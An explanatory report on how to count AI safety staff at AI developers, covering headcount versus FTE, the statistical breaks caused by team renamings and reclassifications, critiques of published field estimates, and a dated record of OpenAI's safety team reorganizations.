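# Reconciling AI safety headcounts after team reorganizations and reclassification

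## What a safety headcount measures and how it breaks

An AI safety headcount is an estimate of how many people at an AI developer work on keeping its models from doing harm. The work ranges from testing a model for dangerous abilities before release to researching why models sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them. Outsiders can rarely see who does this work, so most estimates are name-based counts, which add up the members of teams that have "safety" or a similar word in their name or official description. An activity-based count includes the people who do safety work, whatever their team is called.

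A headcount based on team names can stop tracking the amount of safety work when companies reorganize. Developers rename, merge, split and dissolve teams, and OpenAI alone has done this to its safety teams several times. The count can drop by dozens overnight while everyone continues the same work, or stay flat while people do less safety work. Anyone comparing counts from one year to the next has to work out how much of the difference reflects a real change at the company rather than a change in how people were counted.

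### Heads, hours and shares

Headcount is the number of people who do a kind of work at a given date, however much of their time it takes. A full-time equivalent (FTE) figure weights each person by the share of working time they spend on the work, so two people at half time make one FTE. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international guide to statistics on research and development, defines both measures, which can change differently. For example, a developer might have four people who do only safety work and eight who spend a quarter of their week on it, which gives a headcount of twelve and an FTE of six. If management then asks two of the eight to do safety work full time and takes the other six off it, headcount falls to six but FTE stays at six. One newspaper could correctly report that the company had halved its safety staff, using headcount, and another that its safety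 staffing had not changed, using FTE.

Full-time equivalent (FTE) is closer to what most people want to know, which is how much work gets done, but it is much harder to obtain. Even official statisticians struggle with it. *Public sector employment, UK* (2026), a quarterly bulletin from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), defines FTE as hours worked divided by standard full-time hours. The agency's own survey asks employers for contracted hours, while some of its other suppliers report hours actually worked, and ONS is still investigating how much the mixture matters. Contracted hours would be nearly useless at an AI developer, because an engineer who spends one day a week on safety has a full-time contract like everyone else. An estimator needs to know how that engineer's week is split, and often ends up guessing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a blog post on the size of the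 whole field, gives its totals in FTEs. Its author told a reader in the comments that the fractions for non-technical organizations were guesses and that some may have been too high.

In this report, headcount and FTE both describe a team on a single date. Economists call such a count a stock, and they call the hires, departures and transfers between dates flows. ONS put the UK Civil Service at 557,000 people in June 2026, 1,000 fewer than in March. That difference could come from 1,000 departures and no hires, or from 21,000 departures and 20,000 hires. If fifteen people resign from a safety team of forty and fifteen recruits replace them, the count stays at forty, but the team loses a good deal of experience. A count taken every January and June also misses anyone who joins in February and leaves in May.

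A count can also be reported as a level (the number itself) or as a share of all staff. Shares help in comparing AI developers because the companies differ so much in size and grow so fast that a safety team can double and still become a smaller part of the firm. But a share also depends on the total headcount, which has breaks of its own. If a developer with 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees buys a sales company of 500, the safety share falls from 5% to 4% even though no one in safety has moved. The British figures have the same weakness. ONS reports that 18.0% of people in employment worked in the public sector in June 2026. The number of public employees comes mainly from surveys of employers, but the total comes from the Labour Force Survey. ONS has just revised that survey's figures back to early 2020 and advises readers to use them with caution because of problems with response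 rates.

Safety's share also depends on the total it is divided by. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to estimate that share from published research. A commenter objected that the relevant figure is safety's share of work on frontier language models, and that the labs publish little of that work. DeepMind publishes a lot of other science, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its output. Staff shares can likewise be calculated out of all employees, research staff, or staff who work on the most advanced models, and a series that switches between these denominators will jump.

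### Kinds of structural break

A structural break is a point after which a series no longer measures the same thing in the same way. Official statisticians expect breaks and label them. SDMX, a standard that statistical agencies use to exchange data, includes a field for the reason for a break, typically a change in classifications, methodology, survey scope or data sources. Seven kinds of break are worth distinguishing in safety headcounts.

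| Break | What happens | What a name-based count does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renaming | A team loses the word "safety" from its name, or gains it | Drops or adds the whole team |
| Merger | A safety team joins a larger team | Drops the safety staff, or adds their new colleagues, depending on the new name |
| Split | A team divides and only some successor teams keep a safety name | Drops the members of the others |
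| Dissolution with reassignment | The company closes a team and spreads its members over other teams | Drops everyone, including those who carry on the same work |
| Changed definition of safety | The compiler starts to include, say, cybersecurity staff | Jumps although nobody has moved |
| Changed source | The compiler switches from company statements to employees' online profiles | Jumps by the gap between the two sources |
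| Changed set of companies | The compiler adds or drops a developer | Moves by that developer's entire safety staff |

Companies rename, merge, split and dissolve teams, and these changes often leave some public trace. When the compiler of a headcount changes its definition, source or company list, readers will know only if the compiler records the change. Dissolution is the hardest of these seven changes to interpret because it combines real and apparent change. Some members of the old team continue the same work, some move to other work and some resign, but a count based on team names falls to zero regardless of how many do each.

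A well-meant correction can easily change the set of companies counted. A reader of the field growth post complained that it included Google DeepMind but left out other companies with safety or governance teams, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The author agreed to include more frontier labs. The correction was sensible, but it raises the total by all the staff of the added companies, even if none of them are new. A size threshold has a similar effect on a smaller scale. ONS collects data from public bodies with 20 or more employees, so when a body with 19 employees hires one more, the statistics gain 20 people.

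Most of these breaks involve reclassification, which changes whether people are counted as safety staff without changing what they do. It can be large enough to reverse a trend. For example, when an English school run by a local authority becomes an academy, its staff move from local to central government in the statistics, but their work stays the same. ONS estimates that such conversions moved 21,000 people in the year to June 2026. The published figure for local government fell by 2,000 that year, but without the transfer it would have risen by 19,000. Central government's increase of 34,000 would have been 13,000. These adjustments are possible because ONS publishes the size of the transfer. Someone counting safety staff from outside an AI developer usually has to estimate how many people were reclassified.

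### The accounting identity

All the ways in which a published count can change fit into one line:

**change in the published count = hires − departures + staff who take up safety work − staff who give it up + net reclassification + change in coverage**

Hires are people who come from outside the company to do safety work, and departures are safety staff who leave the company. Staff can also start or stop doing safety work without leaving the company. Net reclassification is the number of people who enter the count without a change in their work, minus the number who leave it without one. It includes changes caused by a new definition of safety. Change in coverage comes from companies that the compiler adds or drops, and from people whom a new source includes but the old one missed.

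Hires, departures and moves into or out of safety work change the number of people doing it, while reclassification and changes in coverage affect how they are counted. This distinction matches SDMX's concept of comparability, the extent to which differences between statistics come from differences between the true values. The same identity holds in an FTE series, but with fractions. A researcher who cuts safety work from half the week to a quarter adds 0.25 to the total for moves out of safety work.

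Let *P* be the published count and *A* the number of people who actually do safety work, over a fixed set of companies. The change in *P* equals the change in *A* plus the change in the error, *P* − *A*. A count that omits the same thirty people every year is always too low, but its year-to-year changes are correct because the error is constant. Breaks distort those changes by changing the error.

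For example, a company might rename a ten-person team from Safety Research to Model Quality while the same ten people continue the same full-time safety projects. The name-based count would fall from ten to zero. Real change would be zero, and net reclassification would be −10.

Suppose instead that the original team keeps its name, but five of its ten members move to product work, making the company's chatbot faster. The name-based count stays at ten, although only five people still do safety work. In the identity, the five who left safety work count as −5 and the published change is zero, so net reclassification must be +5. The five should have dropped out of the count when their work changed, and keeping them in has the same effect as relabelling five product engineers as safety staff.

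| Case | Published change | Real change | Net reclassification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team renamed, work intact | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Name kept, half the team turns to product work | 0 | −5 | +5 |

The name-based count is therefore ten too low after the renaming and five too high after the unannounced change of work. These errors can cancel out. If the renamed team had had five members instead of ten, and both changes had happened at one company in the same year, the published count and the real number would both have fallen by five. The total would have been correct, but it would have left out five people who did safety work and included five who did not.

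One of the two errors is probably easier to notice. A team is renamed on a particular day, so people see the change and can object that the work continues. When five engineers drift into product work over six months, no single event prompts anyone to correct the count. If this is right, the errors that remain in headcount series based on team names will tend to be falsely reassuring.

### What people conclude from a false trend

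Between March and June 2012, Britain's Office for National Statistics reclassified the 196,000 staff of further education and sixth form colleges from the public sector to the private sector. The MJ's *Public sector employment plummets figures show* reported a fall of 235,000 over those three months. The article mentioned the reclassification, but without the colleges the fall was about 39,000, which was too small to justify "plummets" in the headline.

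The same 196,000 people were also counted as growth in private sector jobs. David Cameron, then prime minister, told MPs that there were a million net new private sector jobs since the May 2010 election. Full Fact's *Have a million private sector jobs been created since the election?* found that private employment had risen by nearly 1.1 million since the quarter to June 2010, but by only 874,000 without the reclassified colleges. Measured from the quarter to March 2010, the rise was 1.2 million even without them. A writer at the New Statesman used only the later starting point and accused Cameron of misleading voters. Full Fact concluded, more accurately, that whether the claim holds depends on the baseline.

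The distortion also doesn't fade with time. UK government employment fell by 550,000 between 1992 and 1998, but the Office for Budget Responsibility, the country's fiscal watchdog, estimated in *Reclassification effects on general government employment* that the fall would have been just over 400,000 without the 1993 reclassification of college staff. Roughly a quarter of the apparent six-year cut was therefore a change of category. Alongside its headline series, ONS now publishes series that exclude major reclassifications. Agencies can also use SDMX's *PRE BREAK VALUE* field to record a second observation at the break, calculated by the old method, so that users can see how big the jump was.

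Safety headcounts have no such apparatus, yet people already rely on them. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a column for Bloomberg, judged AI companies by a rough estimate of their staffing and suggested that everyone focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A single estimate can be wrong, but it can't show a false trend. Somebody who repeated it a year later, after a company had renamed its safety team, could report a purge that never took place. Researchers who track the field could make the opposite mistake and treat better coverage as growth. The growth analysis went from 400 FTEs in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, but some of that increase may come from organizations that already existed and that the earlier list missed.

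Regulators and investors might also use safety headcounts as evidence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, from November 2026, alleges an internal culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. Either side could cite staff numbers in such a dispute. A drop in the count would seem to support the charge even if it came from renaming teams, while a steady count would seem to rebut it even if people had moved to product work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to offer its shares to the public, describes the company's legal structure as consistent with a commitment to AI safety. A shareholder who wants to test that commitment might ask for a safety headcount. But once investors or regulators start to reward a high number, the easiest way for any developer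 to raise it is to add "safety" to the name of a product team, without adding any safety work.

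## Published counts of safety staff at AI developers

Most published counts of safety staff at AI developers are educated guesses by outsiders, based on team pages. Stephen McAleese, who writes about AI safety, made such counts for the whole field in 2022 and 2025, and the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson did so for four companies in March 2026. Other researchers have used indirect evidence, such as the papers that developers publish and the jobs they advertise. Hardly any two of these counts cover the same group of people, so they do not form a single series.

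### McAleese's counts of the field

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) defines AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). This excludes people who work on biased algorithms or self-driving cars. The paper counts staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs) and classifies machine learning and conceptual research as technical, and governance and policy work as non-technical.

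McAleese listed every organization that came to mind and estimated the number of researchers at each. The preferred source was a web page naming an organization's researchers, followed by someone who worked there, author counts, and finally LinkedIn. For DeepMind, McAleese counted the different people named on publications tagged as safety. For OpenAI, McAleese first sorted the publications by hand. Author counts don't convert well to full-time equivalents (FTEs), because someone who helped with one safety paper counts as much as someone who works on safety full time, and staff who test models but never publish aren't counted.

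| Developer, 2022 | Technical FTEs (range) | Non-technical FTEs (range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind | 20 (5–60) | 10 (1–20) |
| OpenAI | 20 (5–50) | 10 (1–20) |
| Anthropic | 15 (5–40) | no estimate |

The three developers account for 55 of the field's 277 technical researchers, about a fifth. McAleese rounded the 277 up to 300 and the 86 non-technical researchers up to 100. The first rounding adds 23 people, more than the estimate for DeepMind.

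The range for the technical total, 99 to 558, was calculated by adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. The true total would reach either end only if every estimate were off by the maximum in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would narrow to roughly 200 to 375. But they probably aren't independent, because one person made all the estimates by the same method, and team pages at different companies are likely to be incomplete for the same reasons.

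McAleese changed some of the estimates a lot after readers commented. One reader wrote that OpenAI had more than five non-technical safety staff, and McAleese raised the figure from 5 to 10. Another objected repeatedly to the figures for academic centres, and McAleese cut the estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 10 to 4 and removed two organizations that had no full-time researchers. Nobody had joined or left any of these places. The corrections are sensible, but they show how much one well-informed reader can change a small estimate.

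Earlier estimates of the field were mostly lower. McAleese cites a Vox article's figure of about 50 people working full-time on technical safety in 2020, and other estimates from 2022 of about 100 to 200. The careers organization 80,000 Hours estimated about 300 for 2022, with a range of 100 to 1,500, but included everyone working to reduce existential risk from AI. Comparing Vox's 50 with McAleese's 277 would imply more than fivefold growth in two years. McAleese suggests that the newer estimate might be higher because the field had grown or because the list included more organizations.

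In the 2025 update, McAleese estimated that there were 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organizations and another 500 at 49 non-technical ones. McAleese found the organizations with help from Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then checked their websites, team pages, LinkedIn and research outputs before making what the update's comments call "an intuitive guess" of the headcounts.

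At the AI developers, McAleese tried to include teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, such as Google DeepMind's Mechanistic Interpretability Team. The result is in FTEs, but it is close to a name-based count. An engineer on a product team who spends half the week on safety adds nothing to it, but would add 0.5 to a true FTE count. McAleese acknowledged that large numbers of such people could raise the effective total. He also agreed with a reader from an academic group who made the same complaint about the whole dataset, that it counted people at AI safety organizations rather than people working on AI safety.

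The dataset gives Google DeepMind 30 FTEs. One reader thought its safety team had more than 40 people by then, and another was surprised that the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were so small. McAleese replied that the estimates came partly from the companies' research agendas and outputs, and could be too low because both companies had grown quickly.

The team may well have grown between 2022 and 2025, but the figures of 20 and 30 people don't establish growth of 50%, or any growth. The 2022 range of 5 to 60 includes both 30 and the reader's 40. DeepMind also merged with Google Brain, another of Google's AI research groups, in 2023, so the two figures describe different organizations.

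Comparing datasets can also make a group appear to have shrunk when it may not have. In 2022 McAleese estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had 25 technical researchers. Someone who works there called its 2025 figure a major undercount and suggested 18. The 2025 figure must therefore have been well below 18, which would suggest that the center had lost a large part of its staff. Even 18 is lower than the 2022 estimate, and neither dataset shows whether people left or the 2022 estimate was too high.

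Mistakes in the spreadsheet can be as large as a developer's whole safety team. A reader noticed that Apart Research, a non-profit, appeared twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese confirmed the error and promised to delete one of the rows. If the row with 40 was the wrong one, the error was larger than the spreadsheet's count for Google DeepMind.

### How McAleese filled in the past

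McAleese estimated each organization's size only once per survey, but both posts include a graph that goes back many years. McAleese filled in the earlier years under a current method, which is called back-casting, and used a different rule for each graph.

In 2022, each organization grew in a straight line from its founding to its current size. The post has the line start at zero, though McAleese later described it as starting at one person. With a start of one, an organization founded in year *f*, with *N* researchers in the survey year *T*, had this many in year *t*:

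**1 + (*N* − 1) × (*t* − *f*) / (*T* − *f*)**

The 2025 rule is simpler. It gives the organization *N* researchers in every year since *f*.

The rules give very different 2015 counts for Google DeepMind, which McAleese dated to 2010. With 30 safety researchers in 2025, the company would have had about 11 in 2015 under the straight-line rule and 30 under the flat rule. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 objected that the whole field had at most 30 people then, while the graph showed about 50. Using the straight-line rule for DeepMind alone would lower the graph's total by 19, to about 31. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and attributed the error to the flat rule, using DeepMind as the example.

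Both rules also date the start of safety work to the organization's founding. That is reasonable for a non-profit that exists to do safety research, but an AI developer can run for years before it forms a safety team. In that case, the flat rule counts a full team for years when there was none.

The flat rule also distorts the growth rate, because if organizations never change size, the field can grow only when someone founds a new one. The 2025 model's estimate that technical FTEs grow 21% a year therefore excludes any expansion of developers' existing safety teams. One reader inferred from the 21% that safety was growing more slowly than AI capabilities research, which the reader put at 30–40% a year. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't support it, because the capabilities estimate drew on the expansion of existing companies such as OpenAI. Growing from 277 technical researchers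 in 2022 to 604 in 2025 would take about 30% a year, though the longer list of organizations explains some of that increase.

Another reader noticed that the revisions were all upward. For 2016, McAleese's earlier model estimated fewer than 50 technical researchers, and the new one more than 100. The reader suspected that each survey adds people who had already been working on safety for years, and calculated that the current total might be too low by 50–100%. McAleese attributed the revisions to a longer list of organizations and a new rule that assumed they had always been at full size. Only the longer list supports the reader's suspicion. The rule inflates past counts without affecting the 2025 total, so the 50–100% estimate is probably too high, although some undercount seems likely.

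McAleese also tested the old model's forecast of 484 technical FTEs for 2025 against a "true value" of 604, an error of about 20%. But 604 is itself an estimate from a longer list. If the people on the new rows were already working in 2022, the old model could have predicted growth correctly and still have missed by 120.

### Olson's count of four developers

Olson counted only people at AI companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of Olson's column, roughly 373 (3.4%) of the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety. Anyone building a series from these second-hand numbers should first check them against the column.

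The definition of safety here is unclear. Olson refers to "safety-oriented roles". Mentat says the counting method is undisclosed and that alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Trust and safety staff deal with misuse by customers, a job that existed at internet companies long before chatbots. A count that includes them will be higher, perhaps much higher, than one limited to McAleese's category of existential risk.

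If the 373 people in Olson's total all work full-time on safety, the figure leaves out everyone who works on it part-time. If 1,000 other employees each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add 100 full-time equivalents, over a quarter of Olson's total. The omission would matter less for a trend if the proportion of part-time work stayed the same, but that proportion changes when a company dissolves its safety team and spreads the members across product teams.

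Mentat also gives figures for two individual companies, two or three safety staff at xAI and about 200 at OpenAI, but doesn't make clear whether they are Olson's. If they are, OpenAI accounts for more than half of the total, leaving about 170 people at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. If OpenAI dropped "safety" from the name of a 50-person team and Olson repeated the count by team name, the overall share would fall from 3.4% to 2.9%.

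Olson's count of 373 is almost seven times the 55 technical researchers that McAleese found at three developers less than four years earlier, in 2022. Some of that growth is surely real, since these companies have expanded greatly. But McAleese counted technical work on existential risk, largely from publications, while Olson's safety roles may include policy and trust and safety. Adding McAleese's 20 non-technical staff reduces the increase to fivefold. Including xAI makes little difference if its safety team has only two or three members. The remaining increase could reflect any mix of hiring and differences in definition.

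### Total staff in Anthropic's prospectus

The total number of employees is much easier to find than the number of safety staff, at least for a company that wants to sell shares. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) also puts revenue per employee at $6.6 million, just below Nvidia's. Neither article gives a figure for safety staff.

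Anthropic grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, adding about 210 people a month on average, so any safety share that includes it goes out of date quickly. At that pace, it would have added about 1,300 people between Olson's column and the end of September. If nothing else had changed at any of the four companies, their combined safety share would have fallen from 3.4% to about 3.0% without anyone leaving a safety team or any reduction in safety work. It would be wrong to divide a safety count from March by a total from September.

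The prospectus figures allow a rough test of McAleese's two back-casting rules. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. Working back from the 2026 figure, the flat rule gives 5,300 for the end of 2024. The straight-line rule gives about 3,700, assuming the company started at the beginning of 2021, the founding year McAleese gives. The error could be smaller for safety staff, who may have grown more steadily in number than the sales force. Still, neither rule is reliable for a company that does most of its hiring in the last two years of the series.

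Staff totals for other companies and earlier dates are less complete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, compiles its staff figures for OpenAI and Anthropic from company disclosures and media reports, so discontinuities in those figures can affect any safety share calculated from them.

### Publications about safety

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures research output rather than staff. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, but DeepMind's index starts in 2023. Finke gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which assigned each a probability of being about safety, capabilities or something else. Titles with a safety probability above one half counted as safety. Finke then fitted a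 curve for each company to estimate how the safety share changed over time.

The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which surprised Finke, who had expected Anthropic to be ahead. Finke was cautious about the result because the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, and because a paper listed in an index differs from a post on a company's front page. The method also counts every publication equally, whether two people wrote it or fifty. Finke suggested weighting by the number of authors, which would bring the measure closer to a staff count. Sorting publications by title also has the same weakness as sorting people by team name.

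The most serious objection is the one about frontier research that the labs don't publish. Finke had expected successful results to come out after a delay of six months or so, but the reader who objected thought that only non-public data could answer the question. The size of the bias depends on how much of each kind of work gets out. Let *s* be the true share of research that is about safety, *a* the fraction of safety research that a company publishes, and *b* the fraction of its other research that it publishes. The measured share is then:

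***sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)**

If safety is 10% of a company's research, and the company publishes half of its safety work but only a tenth of the rest, safety makes up 36% of its publications. If the company then publishes a fifth of its other work, that share falls to 22%, even though every researcher is doing the same job. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. Finke suggested, as a possible explanation, that the people behind products such as Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had simply become more vocal.

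Another reader noticed that much of Anthropic's safety research appears only on a separate alignment blog, which the analysis had missed. Researchers drop out of the count when they post their results in a new place, just as they do when their team is renamed. Finke accepted the point and planned a second version. Until someone repeats the analysis with that blog included, the downward trend at Anthropic is weak evidence that the company has moved people away from safety.

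### Job postings

Job postings also give some information about companies' staff. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analyzed open roles at developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, using data from early March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, having grown over the previous year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

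Denain and Hutcheson report no share for safety, and the research share is a poor substitute because many research openings are unrelated to safety and some safety jobs are in engineering or policy. The sample is also small. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its listed roles, which implies about 700 roles in all and around 50 in research. A few more or fewer safety postings would noticeably change any share calculated from those 50.

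Job openings also describe the staff a company wants, which can differ a good deal from the staff it has. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one listing might lead to ten hires or none. For the accounting identity, postings provide some evidence of future hires but none of departures, which require other sources, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate of how many safety researchers had left OpenAI.

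Shares of openings can mislead, just as shares of staff can. Suppose a company advertises 100 jobs, 17 in sales and 15 in research, and then adds only sales jobs until they make up 31% of the list. Research drops from 15% to about 12.5% of openings, although the company is still looking for 15 researchers. Postings are probably more useful for their descriptions, which often explain what a team does. Someone compiling a headcount can use them to decide whether a team with an uninformative name does safety work.

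### Which counts can be compared

Two counts are comparable if they cover the same organizations, use the same definition and unit, and draw on the same kind of source. Few published figures meet that standard. The only pairs in the table that clearly do are those for Anthropic's total staff and for the share of job openings in sales, and neither pair concerns safety.

| Figures | Comparable? | Reason |
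| --- | --- | --- |
| McAleese's technical FTEs: 277 in 2022, 604 in 2025 | Partly | The 2025 list has more organizations. Restricting both years to organizations on both lists would help |
| McAleese's figures for DeepMind: 20 in 2022, 30 in 2025 | Barely | The 2022 range is 5–60, and a merger changed the organization in between |
| Two earlier years on McAleese's 2025 graph | No | The flat rule gives each developer its 2025 size in every year |
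| McAleese's 55 technical FTEs at three developers in 2022, Olson's 373 people at four in 2026 | No | The definition, the unit and the set of companies all differ |
| Olson's 373 safety staff, Anthropic's 5,300 employees | No | One covers four companies in March 2026, the other a single company in September |
| Anthropic's total staff: 940 at the end of 2024, 5,300 in September 2026 | Yes | Both totals come from the same filing, but they include all employees |
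| Finke's safety shares for one company in two different years | Only if its publishing habits stayed the same | A new blog or more product posts would change the share |
| Finke's safety shares for two different companies | No | DeepMind's figure comes from papers, the others from blog posts |
| Denain and Hutcheson's sales shares for one company, a year apart | Yes, for openings | They don't show how many people work there |

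## Recording reorganizations as dated events

An event record is a dated, sourced list of the teams that a company has created, renamed, merged, split or dissolved. Compiling one doesn't alter any figures, but every later correction depends on it, because analysts can only adjust for reorganizations they know about.

### The fields

Ten fields are enough to record most events. The table shows them for the end of Mission Alignment, a small OpenAI team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported it in February 2026.

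| Field | What to enter | Entry for Mission Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date effective | When the change happened, as a range if necessary | January or early February 2026 |
| Date reported | When the public first learned of it | February 2026 |
| Event type | One of the kinds of break, or a change of head | Dissolution with reassignment |
| Predecessor | The team before the change | Mission Alignment |
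| Successors | Teams that took on its staff or work | Several, which OpenAI didn't name |
| Staff affected | A number or a range | 6–8 |
| Stated reason | The company's explanation, in its own terms | Routine reorganization at a fast-moving company |
| Source | The earliest first-hand report | Platformer |
| Confidence | A separate grade for each uncertain field | High that the team ended, low on where people went |
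| Company's reply | What the company confirms or denies, with the date | Confirmed. Members do similar work elsewhere |

A reorganization's effective date and reported date can be weeks apart. In April 2025 Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and politics, reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela no longer ran Preparedness, the OpenAI team that assesses catastrophic risks. Candela had announced the move on LinkedIn the day before, and had changed jobs three weeks before that. The effective date determines which count an event belongs to, while the reported date helps explain mistakes in older counts, whose compilers could only use what was public at the time.

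Online profiles can lag even further behind. According to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, Josh Achiam's website still listed him as head of Mission Alignment after OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the team.

Sources disagree about the size of even this small team. Platformer wrote that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees. The AI newsletter Data Phoenix described a team of six or seven led by Achiam, while dev.ua reported six or seven people besides Achiam. A range of 6–8 covers all three accounts. A count of seven would look more precise but would hide the uncertainty about whether the leader is included.

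The company's stated reason shouldn't determine the event type, because companies describe many kinds of changes as routine reorganizations, including some that end a line of work. The company's reply should go in a separate field, since companies often reply after the first report and may dispute only part of it.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI has reorganized its safety work so often that journalists' tallies disagree. Data Phoenix omitted AGI Readiness when it called Mission Alignment the second mission-focused team to be disbanded, after Superalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness, but not Mission Alignment. A fuller record has at least ten entries.

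| Date effective | Event | Type | Destination of staff or work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Superalignment starts | Creation | Drew on the existing alignment team and other teams |
| By December 2023 | Trust and safety division ends | Reported as a split | Safety Systems, Superalignment, Preparedness |
| May 2024 | Superalignment ends | Dissolution | Other research teams. Both leaders left the company |
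| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry leaves Preparedness | Change of head | Team continued under Candela |
| September 2024 | Mission Alignment starts | Creation | Soon took over some projects from AGI Readiness |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness ends | Dissolution with reassignment | Chief economist's group and other teams |
| By April 2025 | Candela leaves Preparedness | Change of head, possibly more | Work spread over several teams |
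| By February 2026 | Mission Alignment ends | Dissolution with reassignment | Unnamed teams |
| July 2026 | Safety teams move under a research executive | Merger | Safety teams stayed together under a new boss |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness ends, or only loses its head | Disputed | Leads for separate risks |

The 2023 entry for trust and safety is more complicated than the word "split" suggests. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a short news item based on reporting by The Information, said that OpenAI had given up looking for a successor to Dave Willner, who had stepped down as head of trust and safety in July, and that three teams would replace the division. Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Superalignment on controlling AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of new models.

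But Superalignment was already five months old by then, and many of its researchers came from OpenAI's earlier alignment team. OpenAI had also announced Preparedness in October, before the report. (Obsolete dates the team to December, when OpenAI published the framework it works under.) Only Safety Systems looks like a direct successor to trust and safety. If a compiler recorded a single three-way split in December, the alignment researchers would appear to have come from trust and safety, and a count that had excluded trust and safety until then would show them as new safety staff.

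For Superalignment, the number of staff affected is the hard field to fill in. The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) reported on 18 May 2024 that OpenAI had dissolved the team, after its co-leader Jan Leike had resigned over disagreements with the company's leadership. That August, Fortune (2024) published an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of work.) That drop of about 14 covers AGI safety staff across the company over several months, so it does not give the number affected by the dissolution. These people had left OpenAI, so they count as departures in the accounting identity. The number of Superalignment members who stayed and moved to other teams remains unknown.

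In October 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter, later renamed Obsolete, wrote that more than half of the AGI safety staff had left. The original estimate was 14 out of 30, or 47%. The difference is small, but it is a good reason to enter figures from the original report.

AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving, and The Verge's *Departing OpenAI leader says no company is ready for AGI* (2024) mentioned in a subheading that the team was also winding down. Brundage's message to colleagues, reprinted in The Obsolete Newsletter, gave unusual detail about successors. The Economic Research team would join the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, the rest of the staff would go to various other teams, and some projects would go to Mission Alignment, which Achiam was still building.

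People and projects therefore went to different places. A record with a single "successors" column would suggest that Mission Alignment inherited staff from AGI Readiness, which Brundage's message doesn't establish. It is safer to record staff and projects separately, and to choose a main successor only after someone has traced where individuals went. Brundage also described Economic Research as part of AGI Readiness "until recently", so there had been an earlier, little-noticed reorganization. A headcount of the team taken between the two reorganizations would have been lower than one taken before both.

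A change of team leader belongs in the record even though it barely affects the count, because people easily mistake it for a larger change. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI had moved Mądry, who set up Preparedness, to another role in its research organization. A few months later, in 2024, the Obsolete Newsletter wrote that his safety responsibilities had gone to a different team, but in a 2025 article it wrote that Candela had taken over Preparedness. The 2024 wording suggests that work moved between teams, but the 2025 account of a new leader for the team is more specific and probably right.

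The 2025 article also mentions that OpenAI had put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees whose chair rotates every year. Committee members usually have other jobs too, so a compiler who treated the group as a new team could count some people twice.

The merger of July 2026 could cause a much larger error. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese's title became VP of Research and Safety, and Saachi Jain temporarily replaced Heidecke. Formally, only the reporting lines changed, so the count should stay the same. But a compiler who read "Research and Safety" as the name of a safety team would add all the researchers under Glaese, while one who treated safety as part of research might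 remove the safety teams from the count.

### Whether Mission Alignment was a safety team

Some coverage of Mission Alignment's end probably confused it with OpenAI's Alignment team, a separate group of researchers. Data Phoenix wrote that Mission Alignment's task included some aspects of "safe and trustworthy AI development". OpenAI's job advert *Researcher, Alignment* describes the Alignment team's purpose in similar terms, as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

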